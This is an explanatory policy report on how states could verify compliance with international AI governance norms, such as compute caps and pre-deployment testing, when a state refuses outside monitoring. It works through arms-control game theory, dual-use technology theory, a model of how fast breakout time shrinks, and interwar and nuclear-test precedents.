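# Verifying compliance with international AI governance norms when states refuse external monitoring

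## AI norms between states and what it means to refuse monitoring

International AI governance is the set of rules, declarations and institutions through which states try to manage advanced AI together. Most of it so far consists of norms, which are shared statements of what governments and companies ought to do, and few of them are legally binding. Once a government has accepted a norm, other governments want to know whether it complies. Monitoring is collecting information about what a state does, for instance by photographing a building from orbit or reading the meters inside it. Verification is judging from that information whether the state keeps a commitment. The state whose compliance is in question is the Prover, and the state or body that checks it is the Verifier.

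A Prover can claim to comply while refusing all outside monitoring. For example, a government might promise never to train an AI model above a certain size, declare every year that it has kept the promise, and bar foreigners from the data centres, laboratories and military networks where such training would take place. It may well be honest. Access that is good enough to show compliance can also expose weapons work or trade secrets, and this transparency-security trade-off gives honest governments a reason to refuse too. Other governments still have to decide whether to keep restraining themselves. What they can check depends first on what the norm requires states to do, and the norms of 2026 require rather little.

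### The norms of 2026 and their provisions for checking

The United Nations has the most established institutions. Its member states adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024 that proposed a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments, and the General Assembly established both in August 2025 (dpa-AFX, 2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a first preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and added a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control in September, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). In a speech published by the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres said that the panel supplies evidence and the Global Dialogue supplies direction. The panel's evidence concerns the technology's capabilities and risks, and neither body is responsible for judging whether a particular government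 keeps its promises.

The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a document dated 21 September 2026 that carries the names of 22 leaders. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body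 to oversee AI development*, 2026).

The Call provides for much less than the comparison suggests. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined. The United States and China were not among its first signatories. A government that endorses the Call agrees to explore creating something that might later enable verification, which it can do without giving inspectors access to any site.

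The Paris Call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November. It is more detailed, but mostly about companies. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promise to publish the capabilities, limits and known risks of their models, to let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and to build in ways of shutting them down. Signatories will put non-sensitive evaluation results in a public repository and strengthen early warning of serious incidents, including possible losses of control. Governments promise to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage. On this account, a government could keep all its promises while running a secret training programme, because none of these commitments covers models the state itself trains.

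Six countries and ten companies initially signed the declaration, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among them. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron put the figure at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. In Global News's *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the contents, but that such a text never works without regulators to follow it up.

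The newest of these initiatives comes from a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, where on 23 November Guterres asked states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as Arab News quoted him. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models among the planned contents. Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

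This too is an appeal, not a treaty. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* adds that Guterres wants compatible national approaches rather than a single model, that there is no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing, and that the summit left out military AI. That omission matters a good deal for verification. Guterres said in Bridgetown that the capacity to turn AI into weapons lies with two countries and a limited number of companies.

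The checks in all these texts therefore apply to a model or the company that built it. No committee of states or state-appointed experts currently has the power to find that a government has broken an AI norm. Refusal can still have consequences, because an outside evaluator can reach a company only if its government allows it. A government that forbids its developers to admit foreign evaluators has refused monitoring on their behalf.

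### Four kinds of refusal

A state can refuse inspection in at least four ways, which leave the Verifier in quite different positions. Suppose a treaty prohibits members from training a model with more than a fixed amount of computation and allows inspectors to visit data centres.

A state that stays outside a treaty has no obligations to its members under it, so strictly there is no compliance to judge. If satellite images and trade records suggest an enormous training run on the state's territory, the members may respond to the danger, but they cannot accuse the state of breaking the treaty. The United States and China were in roughly this position when other governments first signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call and the Paris Call.

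A state can also join an agreement on condition that nobody inspects its sites. Under such a closed agreement, the state has a duty and can violate it, but others must rely on what they learn from outside. The condition by itself is weak evidence of bad faith, because the state asked for it before anyone suspected anything and it covers every site alike. Both a government with real secrets to protect and one that planned to cheat would want such a clause.

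The Verifier learns more when a state blocks a particular visit. The state has accepted inspection in general but turns inspectors away from one building on one date, so the Verifier has reason to ask what is different about that building. The state may have an innocent reason, such as protecting a weapons laboratory that has nothing to do with AI. But if the treaty gave inspectors a right to enter, the state has broken the access rule whatever the building contains. A committee could then find that the state breached its duty to admit inspectors without ruling on whether it exceeded the training limit.

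Finally, a state can withdraw access it once gave. The Verifier keeps what it learned earlier, perhaps a list of sites and the number of chips at each. This baseline is very useful in the first weeks but less so each month after that, because the state can buy, build and move equipment unseen. The timing of the withdrawal is also evidence. Ending inspections during a wider diplomatic quarrel is less suspicious than ending them the week after inspectors ask about a new power line.

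Any of the four can apply to part of a country. The most likely arrangement for AI is probably that a government lets outsiders into some commercial data centres but keeps every military one closed. The Verifier would then know a lot about the places where a violation is least likely.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

A state that admits no inspectors may still tell others what it has, for example twelve large data centres with 400,000 AI chips between them. This declaration is correct if the twelve sites exist and hold that many chips, and complete if the state left nothing out, such as a thirteenth site.

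Visits to the twelve declared sites could settle whether the declaration describes them correctly, but would reveal little about whether it omits others, since inspectors visit only the sites the state has declared. A satellite may find a thirteenth site and so show that the declaration was incomplete, but it cannot count the chips inside the other twelve. A search that finds nothing is evidence that the declaration is complete only to the extent that the search would have found a hidden site.

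Definitions differ on how much certainty verification requires. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) take "verify" to mean that nations can detect non-compliance, and they assume an opponent who is actively hiding it. They want warnings that arrive before the violator gains a meaningful advantage and are reliable enough that a violation would very probably be detected. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) describe verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether others comply. This second definition suits closed agreements better, because a Verifier without access can rarely be certain whether a state complies, and its confidence will differ from one norm to the next.

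### Why chips are easier to check than data or algorithms

Three inputs go into an AI model: data, algorithms and computation. Nearly all proposals for verification start from the third. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, and its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at approximately 10^25 FLOP. To a first approximation,

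C = N × p × u × t

where C is training compute, N the number of chips, p the peak number of operations each chip performs per second, u the share of that peak that the developer achieves in practice, and t the length of the run in seconds. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision usual in training. With 10,000 of them at 40 per cent of peak, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Those 10,000 chips draw around 10 megawatts, which is a load the size of several thousand homes. Other chips are convertible into "H100-equivalents" by their speed.

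Because u can never exceed 1, a Verifier who knows roughly how many chips a state has can use the formula to calculate the most computation it could have used for training. A state with 1,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year of perfect use, so the Verifier would know without an on-site inspection that it could not exceed a cap of 10^26 that year. A state with a million chips could easily break the cap, but it could also be using them to answer questions from the public, and the Verifier could not tell which from the chip count alone.

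Chips are relatively easy to count. Wasil and colleagues note that only a few entities can manufacture advanced ones, and that the latest generation depends on lithography machines from a single company, ASML of the Netherlands. The finished chips are physical goods that pass through customs, need electricity and give off heat. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are files that a developer can copy in minutes and carry out on a drive, leaving no trace that a satellite or a customs officer could detect. A Verifier has to read them to check them, and a Prover with secrets will not allow that.

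Compute is a convenient measure, but it is only a proxy for what states worry about, which is what a model can do. As algorithms improve, developers get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a fixed cap allows more capable models every year. A Verifier could establish with high confidence that a state respected the cap and still miss a dangerous model.

### Methods sorted by the consent they need

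Wasil and colleagues describe ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres, and sort them by whose permission each one needs. This is the most useful way to sort them when a state refuses monitoring.

National technical means need no permission from the suspected state. In arms control the phrase usually refers to a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection. Wasil and colleagues extend it to five methods: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They also name a way to evade each one. A state can put a data centre underground and pump its heat into a lake, place it next to a power plant, buy through shell companies, make its own chips, or let very few people know. Some of these methods can also require consent. Spies might obtain grid data without it, but measuring devices on the grid would normally need it, as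 would the regular staff interviews that Wasil and colleagues suggest to help whistleblowers.

Access-dependent methods are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Inspectors could match chips against a declared inventory, read activity logs, or interview staff and review code. These inspections can provide information that satellites cannot, but a state that refuses monitoring blocks all of them.

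The remaining two methods use chips that report their location and chips that report forbidden uses. As a precedent, Wasil and colleagues cite Nvidia graphics processors whose firmware and drivers could detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. These methods mainly require permission from the states where chipmakers operate, so a Prover that imports its chips might be subject to some monitoring without its consent, while one with its own factories would not. Chips already in circulation lack these features, and owners could alter the firmware or fake a chip's location.

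Wasil and colleagues hope that several imperfect methods together will make up for one another's weaknesses. That is plausible when all three classes of method are available, but with only the first, some gaps remain, because none of its five methods reveals much about what software is doing inside a known building. The more optimistic findings in the field need the same caution. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their conclusion is about states that consent to a good deal of verification. One scheme they describe requires special hardware inside the Prover's data centres and a further data centre that both sides have verified. For AI in weapons and other mobile devices, they expect severe political obstacles even to negotiated checks.

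### From a norm to an observable fact

Before choosing a method, a Verifier has to turn the norm into a fact that someone could in principle observe. Some norms require an event, such as a safety test, and a Prover that refuses wider access can still support its claim of compliance by handing over only the records of that event. A cap on training requires that no training above the cap took place anywhere in the country, which no selection of documents can show. Under an incident-reporting norm, a state that reports nothing may have had no incidents or may have hidden them, and the Verifier needs another source of information about incidents to tell the difference.

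| Type of norm | Standing in December 2026 | Fact that someone would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Compute limits | None of the four initiatives sets one; the Finnish-Norwegian Call mentions capability thresholds without defining them | No training run under the state's control went over the cap. In practice: how many chips the state has, where they are, and how long they worked on one model |
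| Tests before release | Requested of companies in the Finnish-Norwegian Call; the Paris Call includes independent evaluation | Qualified evaluators tested the model before anyone deployed it, had enough access to judge it, and tested the same version that the developer then released |
| Incident reporting | In the Finnish-Norwegian Call and the Paris Call, and among Guterres's requests in Bridgetown; the United States and China also have a channel of their own | Every serious incident that occurred led to a timely and accurate report |
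| Limits on military use | Outside the Bridgetown summit's scope; some governments have separately pledged human control over nuclear weapons decisions | Which software runs in a weapon or command system, what it has authority to do, and whether a person really takes the decision in operation |

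## When an agreement can hold without access to the territory

A government that is complying with an agreement may still refuse inspection because inspectors would learn about more than its compliance. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists what foreign inspectors might ask to see when checking that no training run in a large data centre has passed an agreed limit: chip inventories, the way the chips are connected, how busy they are, network traffic and the training job itself. A rival could also use these records to work out how fast the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

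In the 1990s, American drug makers lobbied against a protocol for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025). AI developers would have similar worries about their training methods.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes this transparency-security trade-off as present in every agreement with monitoring, although its severity varies. Harack and colleagues note that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether compliance can be verified. If the Prover refuses access, feasibility can therefore depend on how well others can verify compliance from outside its territory.

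### Two states and a decision to open or close

The most developed answer comes from political science. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms races, even though arms races are expensive. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting the other side inspect, so something must make inspection dangerous.

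Their model has a Prover, which can arm itself, and a Verifier, which can respond. "Arming" can stand for any forbidden project that would shift the balance of power, such as a secret training run. The two states dispute some set of issues, and the game repeats over many short periods:

1. The Verifier either takes a costly action, which ends the game, or offers a division of the disputed issues for that period. The costly action could be war, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
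2. The Prover chooses to be open or closed to monitoring. It then accepts the offer or rejects it, and rejection also ends the game in conflict.
3. If it accepts, the Prover decides whether to invest in arming. The investment has a cost and may fail.
4. If the investment succeeds, everyone knows at once. If it fails, the Verifier may or may not discover the attempt, and its chances are better when the Prover is open.

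Without an agreement, the Prover stays closed and invests in arms, and the Verifier either tolerates this or resorts to conflict. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman point out that the Prover stays closed because openness would help the Verifier in a conflict, and the Verifier would then offer the Prover less. The Prover isn't trying to hide its arms programme, since both sides already know that it is arming.

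An agreement can help both sides avoid arming and conflict. The Prover promises not to arm, and in return the Verifier makes more generous offers. If the Verifier catches the Prover cheating, it stops making those offers and the two go back to arming or conflict.

### The condition for a closed agreement

Coe and Vaynman prove that a closed agreement can hold if and only if

δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

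| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much the next period counts compared with this one | 0.9 |
| λ | Probability that one period of secret investment succeeds | 0.1 |
| τc | Probability that the Verifier, looking only from outside, detects an unsuccessful investment | To be found |
| S | The surplus: what the two states together save, over the whole future, by keeping the agreement | 2, then 1 |
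| k | Cost to the Prover of one period of investment | 0.05 |
| W | The Prover's long-run value once it has armed | 7 |
| V | The Prover's long-run value if the deal collapses before it has armed | 1 |

The inequality compares honesty with a single attempt to cheat. The Verifier can offer an honest Prover at most V + S, because if it gave away more than the surplus, it would do better without the agreement. Since these benefits start in the next period, honesty is worth at most δ(V + S) today.

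A cheating Prover loses k now. With probability λ it succeeds and gets W. With probability (1 − λ)τc it fails and the Verifier finds out, which leaves it with V. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and still has V + S. Subtracting the value of cheating from the value of honesty gives the condition. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the surplus that the Prover would forfeit, weighted by the chance of forfeiting it, which includes λ because success also ends the agreement.

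In an example with invented numbers, the disputed issues are worth 1 per period, and therefore 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 over the whole future. If the agreement collapses, the Verifier gets 7, the Prover gets 1, and conflict destroys the other 2. A Prover that managed to arm would get 7, so W − V = 7 − 1 = 6. The temptation on the right side is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.49. The left side is 0.18 + 1.62τc, so the agreement holds if τc is at least about 0.19.

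That is a fairly modest requirement. A Verifier that misses four out of five failed attempts in any one period can still deter the Prover, because cheating usually takes many periods. If the Prover kept trying until it succeeded or was caught, it would be caught about 63 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that conflict becomes less wasteful and would leave the Verifier with 8, so that S falls to 1. The left side shrinks to 0.09 + 0.81τc, and outside detection must reach about 0.49. The secret programme is unchanged, but the Prover has less to lose from a collapse, so the Verifier has to catch cheating more often.

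### What the condition implies for AI

Nobody can measure S or W for a real pair of governments, so we cannot use the formula to calculate how good satellites or spies must be. It is more useful for showing which features of an AI agreement make it easier or harder to sustain without access to the territory.

Whether violations can be detected from outside depends heavily on what the agreement forbids. Coe and Vaynman expect limits on warships to be easier to sustain in a closed agreement than limits on equally powerful cyber weapons, because a warship is large and looks unlike anything civilian. A ban on building data centres above a certain size somewhat resembles the warship case, while a rule about which programs an existing data centre may run is much closer to the cyber case.

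Secret AI work at military sites is even harder to detect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a treaty against building AI far beyond human ability. It acknowledges that states may struggle to detect secret work at these sites, even with national technical means. It suggests that whistleblowers, who might themselves be frightened of the technology, could help expose it.

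The detection required also rises with λ, the chance of quick success. Coe and Vaynman observe that a country skilled in nuclear technology needs closer watching than a beginner because its secret programme would probably succeed sooner. The same should apply to a state that already has advanced chips, experienced engineers and models close to the frontier. If λ doubles to 0.2 in the first illustration, the detection required rises from 0.19 to about 0.47.

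An agreement also needs less monitoring when cheating would bring little advantage. One that leaves a state a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one that leaves it none, since a few extra warheads matter less to a state that has many. By analogy, a cap that still allows every party to have strong models would be easier to sustain than a complete halt, provided that secretly exceeding it would bring only a small advantage. However, Daley considers it possible that a large enough lead in frontier AI would be durable and decisive, in which case the temptation to cheat would be enormous and the leading state would have little interest in being monitored.

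The existing norms are weak because the surplus, S, is small. This is the reward that other signatories could take away after a violation. The declarations of 2026 promise hardly any such reward, and when S is close to zero, even good detection does little to deter violations. This is a problem even for incident reporting, which might otherwise need hardly any monitoring because a government gains rather little by hiding an AI incident.

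Two of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. First, Coe and Vaynman assume that a newly armed state reveals its success to bargain from strength. A government with a secret and very capable model might prefer to use it quietly, for espionage or research, while still receiving the agreement's benefits. The formula would then understate the temptation to cheat. Second, the model assumes there are no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that the results would mostly hold with a modest rate of false alarms, but that a high rate makes agreements harder to sustain because an honest state may be punished anyway. False alarms could be common with AI, since an ordinary commercial data centre can look much like a forbidden one.

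### When inspectors make an agreement possible

Suppose the probability of detecting a violation from outside is only 0.10 in the illustration, which is too low for a closed agreement. The Prover can raise the chance of detection by admitting inspectors or handing over records. This open agreement has to pass two tests.

The first is the same inequality as before, with the detection rate under openness, τo, in place of τc. S and V may also change, since the Verifier could punish cheating by attacking a state that it has just inspected. The second test is new:

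1 + δG − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

G is what the Verifier could get from conflict after using everything it has learned from access, and V is defined as before. The left side adds up what the two states could secure by walking away, the Verifier by exploiting its new knowledge and the Prover by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm openly. The 1 represents the current period, which they have already divided. If the left side exceeds the right, no division of the disputed issues will keep both states in the agreement.

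Suppose the inspectors raise detection to 0.60 but also learn enough to improve the Verifier's result in a conflict from 7 to 8, while the Prover's stays at 1. The surplus drops to 1 and the detection required rises to 0.49. The agreement holds, but with much less margin than the detection rate alone would suggest. The second test fails once G passes about 8.46. Even perfect detection would not save the agreement then, because the Verifier would rather use what the inspectors learned than keep the agreement.

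Coe and Vaynman call the minimum level of openness the transparency requirement and the maximum the security requirement. An open agreement is possible only when the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

The model also implies that an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if access revealed nothing of military use. With perfect monitoring, a Verifier would learn of a violation immediately and could respond as it would have without an agreement. It would lose nothing by signing, and both sides would save money in the meantime. Fear of cheating therefore prevents agreement in the model only when it is combined with fear of what inspectors will learn.

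The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what else inspectors could learn at the site. They would find few military secrets at a civilian firm's plant in a country with a free press, but at a site run by the armed forces of a closed state they might learn about the quality of other weapons, corruption or divisions among officers. This would explain why a government might open its commercial data centres but keep its military ones closed, even if both contain the same chips.

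Coe and Vaynman support the theory with evidence from Iraq's weapons programmes, naval and land arms between the world wars, and the Cold War. Those arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in very important cases, but it did not necessarily cause 40 per cent of arming. They also chose the cases, partly for variety, and it is less certain how often the trade-off decides the outcome elsewhere.

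Some measures could make verification less intrusive. A trusted third party could inspect and report only whether the state complied, although the inspected state may suspect that its rival's spies have joined the team. Better satellites could make inspectors unnecessary. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests visiting only the largest clusters and checking only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with their remote monitoring.

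Such schemes need what Daley calls "filterability". The monitoring channel should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. Daley considers it still conjecture that anyone can build this for frontier computing against a hostile state.

Daley also warns that better technology can make agreement harder. AI tools that help a Verifier spot a forbidden training run can also extract more secrets from harmless-looking compliance data. For example, a series of brief reports on total chip use may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. The Prover also has to consider future tools, since the Verifier can store the data. It therefore shares less, which leaves the other side more uncertain and leads its politicians to ask for more access.

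Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley argues that domestic politics strongly influences how much doubt is acceptable, because opponents of an agreement can always describe another way to cheat. This complicates Coe and Vaynman's model, which derives the necessary level of transparency from the two states' payoffs. Coe and Vaynman answer the domestic explanation by arguing that the trade-off comes first, and that hawks block agreements because the other side will not accept monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy them. Both accounts may be right. Hawks with higher standards raise the transparency requirement, and a severe trade-off then makes it impossible to meet.

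### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

Some technologies create a severe trade-off almost wherever they appear. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain this with two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Observers assess it by the technology's physical appearance, how developers build it, where and how states deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version can become a military one. When distinguishability is low, a verifier has to look more closely.

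Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It is usually higher for cheap technologies with many uses. High integration makes close inspection more damaging to the inspected state, because inspectors who come to see one weapon will also learn about many other systems that share its parts, factories or bases.

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
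|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects. Example: long-range rockets since 1970, with a mix of verification measures | Detection is difficult but inspection is tolerable. Example: nuclear technology, with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Inspection is risky but often avoidable. Example: warships, checked by each state's own intelligence | "Dead zone". Examples: cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and space weapons since 1970 |

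Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies, splitting some into periods as the technology changed, which gave 29 cases. They rate the support for their theory as strong in 23 cases, moderate in one and neutral in five. All five technologies in the dead zone fit the pattern to some degree. Four had no arms control agreement in the period, and the fifth, biotechnology, had a convention without verification. The pattern is more suggestive than conclusive, because Vaynman and Volpe rated the cases themselves and only five are in the dead zone.

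They place AI in the dead zone as well and predict "insurmountable challenges" for efforts to control it. Any sign of military purpose would be deep inside the code, and a state that revealed its code might also expose other weapons and products.

That judgement is an extrapolation, because the 24 technologies are all weapons or platforms that carry weapons. Vaynman and Volpe deliberately left out components such as microprocessors and technologies that only improve other arms, as much of AI does. The prediction also concerns military applications of AI, and an agreement could regulate something else.

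*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies the idea of distinguishability to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. Hickey rates the distinguishability of algorithms very low, data low, and computing power low to medium. The same chips can support climate modelling or military planning. Software in a finished system rates medium, and military hardware rates high, because a missile system can do only a few things and would need costly changes to do others. A Verifier might therefore recognise an AI-guided weapon from its hardware but learn almost nothing about the model inside it.

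A limit on training compute avoids part of the problem if it applies to every large training run, military or civilian, because the Verifier does not need to know what the model is for. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that between the wars, the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles. They would not have had to tell army lorries from commercial ones, but they would have lost civilian vehicles. A strict cap on AI training would similarly stop work in medicine or science that nobody considers dangerous.

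Such a cap would move AI only partly out of the dead zone, because a count of chips does not show how they are being used. Hickey thinks heat and heavy use of power and water could help identify training from outside, though computing remains a coarse indicator of intent. Integration would still be high. At best, then, a compute cap belongs with limits on warships and aircraft, for which states have relied on their own intelligence or tightly restricted inspections. A rule on the software inside military systems would stay in the dead zone.

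Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states in this position regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. Others can observe an attack without inspecting the system that carried it out, but they can respond only after the damage is done. In a later paper, summarised in the introduction to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" and agree on verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or safety protocols that would make military AI recognisable. But a state that refuses all monitoring has no obvious reason to label its military systems honestly.

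### A response window that shrinks

Detection is useful only if it leaves time to act. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) studies how much time there is and how it changes while an agreement is in force. It considers two countries, one six months behind the other, that stop advancing their AI capabilities but continue safety research.

The lagging country, the follower, can catch up through its own research and by absorbing the leader's ideas. At first, 81 per cent of its progress comes from the leader's ideas, but they contribute less as the gap closes. A follower that starts cheating on the first day therefore needs 12 months, twice its original lag, to reach the level at which the leader froze. The leader has those 12 months to respond, less any time it needs to restart its own programme.

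During the pause, both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more computing power for the same task. It could catch up in 8.61 months after 12 months of compliance, and in 5.74 months after 24. From outside, the gap between the two countries' models would look unchanged.

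Gan combines this with a game about monitoring. If the Verifier's findings arrive at random at an average rate of m per month while a violation is under way, the probability of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). The payoffs for each country are 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for an unanswered breakout and 1.0 for a race. Deterrence then requires

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

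A shorter window requires more frequent findings, which means spending more on monitoring. Each country gains 1.5 from restraint compared with a race and will not spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's baseline cost of 27 per unit of m, each will buy at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings per month. Dividing 0.383 by this rate gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

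| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Can cooperation be supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The window reaches its critical length at month 18.9, after which cooperation can no longer be supported. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can be supported until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation can be supported only until month 10.9.

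As in Coe and Vaynman's model, deterrence does not require near-certain detection. At the start, the Verifier has a 32 per cent chance of detecting a breakout within the window, which is just enough to make cheating unattractive. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, so a Verifier that regards a successful breakout as a catastrophe would want far more monitoring than the table indicates.

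Rivals that are closer to each other have less time. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement could begin at the baseline cost, but one could at half that cost, where the critical window is 3.45 months. For two countries with equal capabilities, the result depends on how large a secret lead must be to be decisive. Cooperation can be supported until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, but it can never be supported if six months is enough.

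These dates are not forecasts. Gan states that the national payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative, and takes several technical targets from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the game, findings are always true and become public, the payoffs stay fixed throughout the pause, and the follower's response window if the leader cheats is fixed at 12 months.

Gan assumes that a frozen leader decisively loses its position once the follower overtakes it. Yet in the same calibration, a leader that waited out the full 36 months and then restarted would still reach the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. When the follower overtakes the leader matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country can use it to attack or coerce before the other catches up.

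As long as chips accumulate during a pause and the rest of the model stays fixed, a later breakout takes less time. This result is more robust than the model's dates. An agreement that also limited the stock of chips would slow the decline in breakout time, and a Verifier could check part of such a limit from outside the territory.

A closed agreement can hold for less time than Gan's main example suggests, because Gan's countries can buy as much monitoring as they are willing to pay for, while a Verifier without access has only what its satellites and informants provide. If they provide 0.0445 findings per month during cheating, or on average one about every 22 months, the table implies that the Verifier can deter a breakout for about a year. After that it needs a better source, a faster response or a new agreement.

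More access would be the natural remedy, but Gan's model counts only the resources that monitoring consumes, not the risk it poses to the Prover's security. Coe and Vaynman model that risk, and combining the two models makes the outlook worse. Gan's response window roughly halves in two years, which resembles a doubling of Coe and Vaynman's λ, the chance that one period of secret work succeeds. In the illustration above, that doubling raises the detection needed for a closed agreement from 0.19 to 0.47. It also lowers the highest conflict value that the Verifier can safely gain from access, from about 8.46 to 7.86, because a Prover that can arm faster has more to gain by expelling the inspectors. So a Prover might accept an inspection scheme in the first year of a pause and have good reason to reject the stricter one that the Verifier needs by the third.

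## Arms limits that were checked from outside

Between 1922 and 1974, rival powers signed several arms agreements that did not allow inspections. Each side relied on its own spies, seismometers, aircraft or satellites to check compliance. These were closed agreements in the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, and most of them held reasonably well for what they covered. But they covered rather little, because negotiators mostly left out anything an outsider could not observe. The good record therefore owes as much to the choice of limits as to the quality of the monitoring.

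### Battleships between the wars

The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of large warships but did not provide for inspection. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. Coe and Vaynman find that spies and press reports were enough to reveal whether one was under construction. In 1932 the British Admiralty considered inspection unnecessary for counting ships or measuring guns, because "there can be no real doubt as to the facts in such matters".

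Tonnage was harder to judge, because an observer could see that a ship existed and roughly how long it was, but not how much armour it carried. The Admiralty accepted that espionage would miss a small excess, but was too optimistic in expecting to notice a large one. Germany and Japan both cheated on their naval commitments, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control*. Under a later agreement with Britain, Germany declared that its battleship Bismarck would displace 35,000 tons and then built a ship of nearly 42,000. British naval intelligence largely accepted the declared figure.

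Still, the treaties restrained spending on large warships for more than a decade. They ended because Japan and Germany no longer wanted limits, which better detection would not have changed. Japan gave formal notice that it was leaving.

The same governments also discussed limits on air forces, without success. Factories that made commercial aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and American officials ruled out direct limits because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended. Photographs could help analysts count an air force, but analysts could learn little from them about its reserves or how fast it could expand in wartime. Allied inspectors had managed to separate civil from military aviation in Germany after the First World War, so it could be done with access. Britain would not accept such access for itself, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks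 of war material had fallen.

### Nuclear tests above and below ground

In the late 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Tests in the open air were easy to detect from abroad because they produced a bright flash, a pressure wave that travelled thousands of kilometres, and radioactive debris that aircraft could collect outside the testing country's borders. Underground tests produced mainly seismic waves, and the instruments of the time could not reliably distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake.

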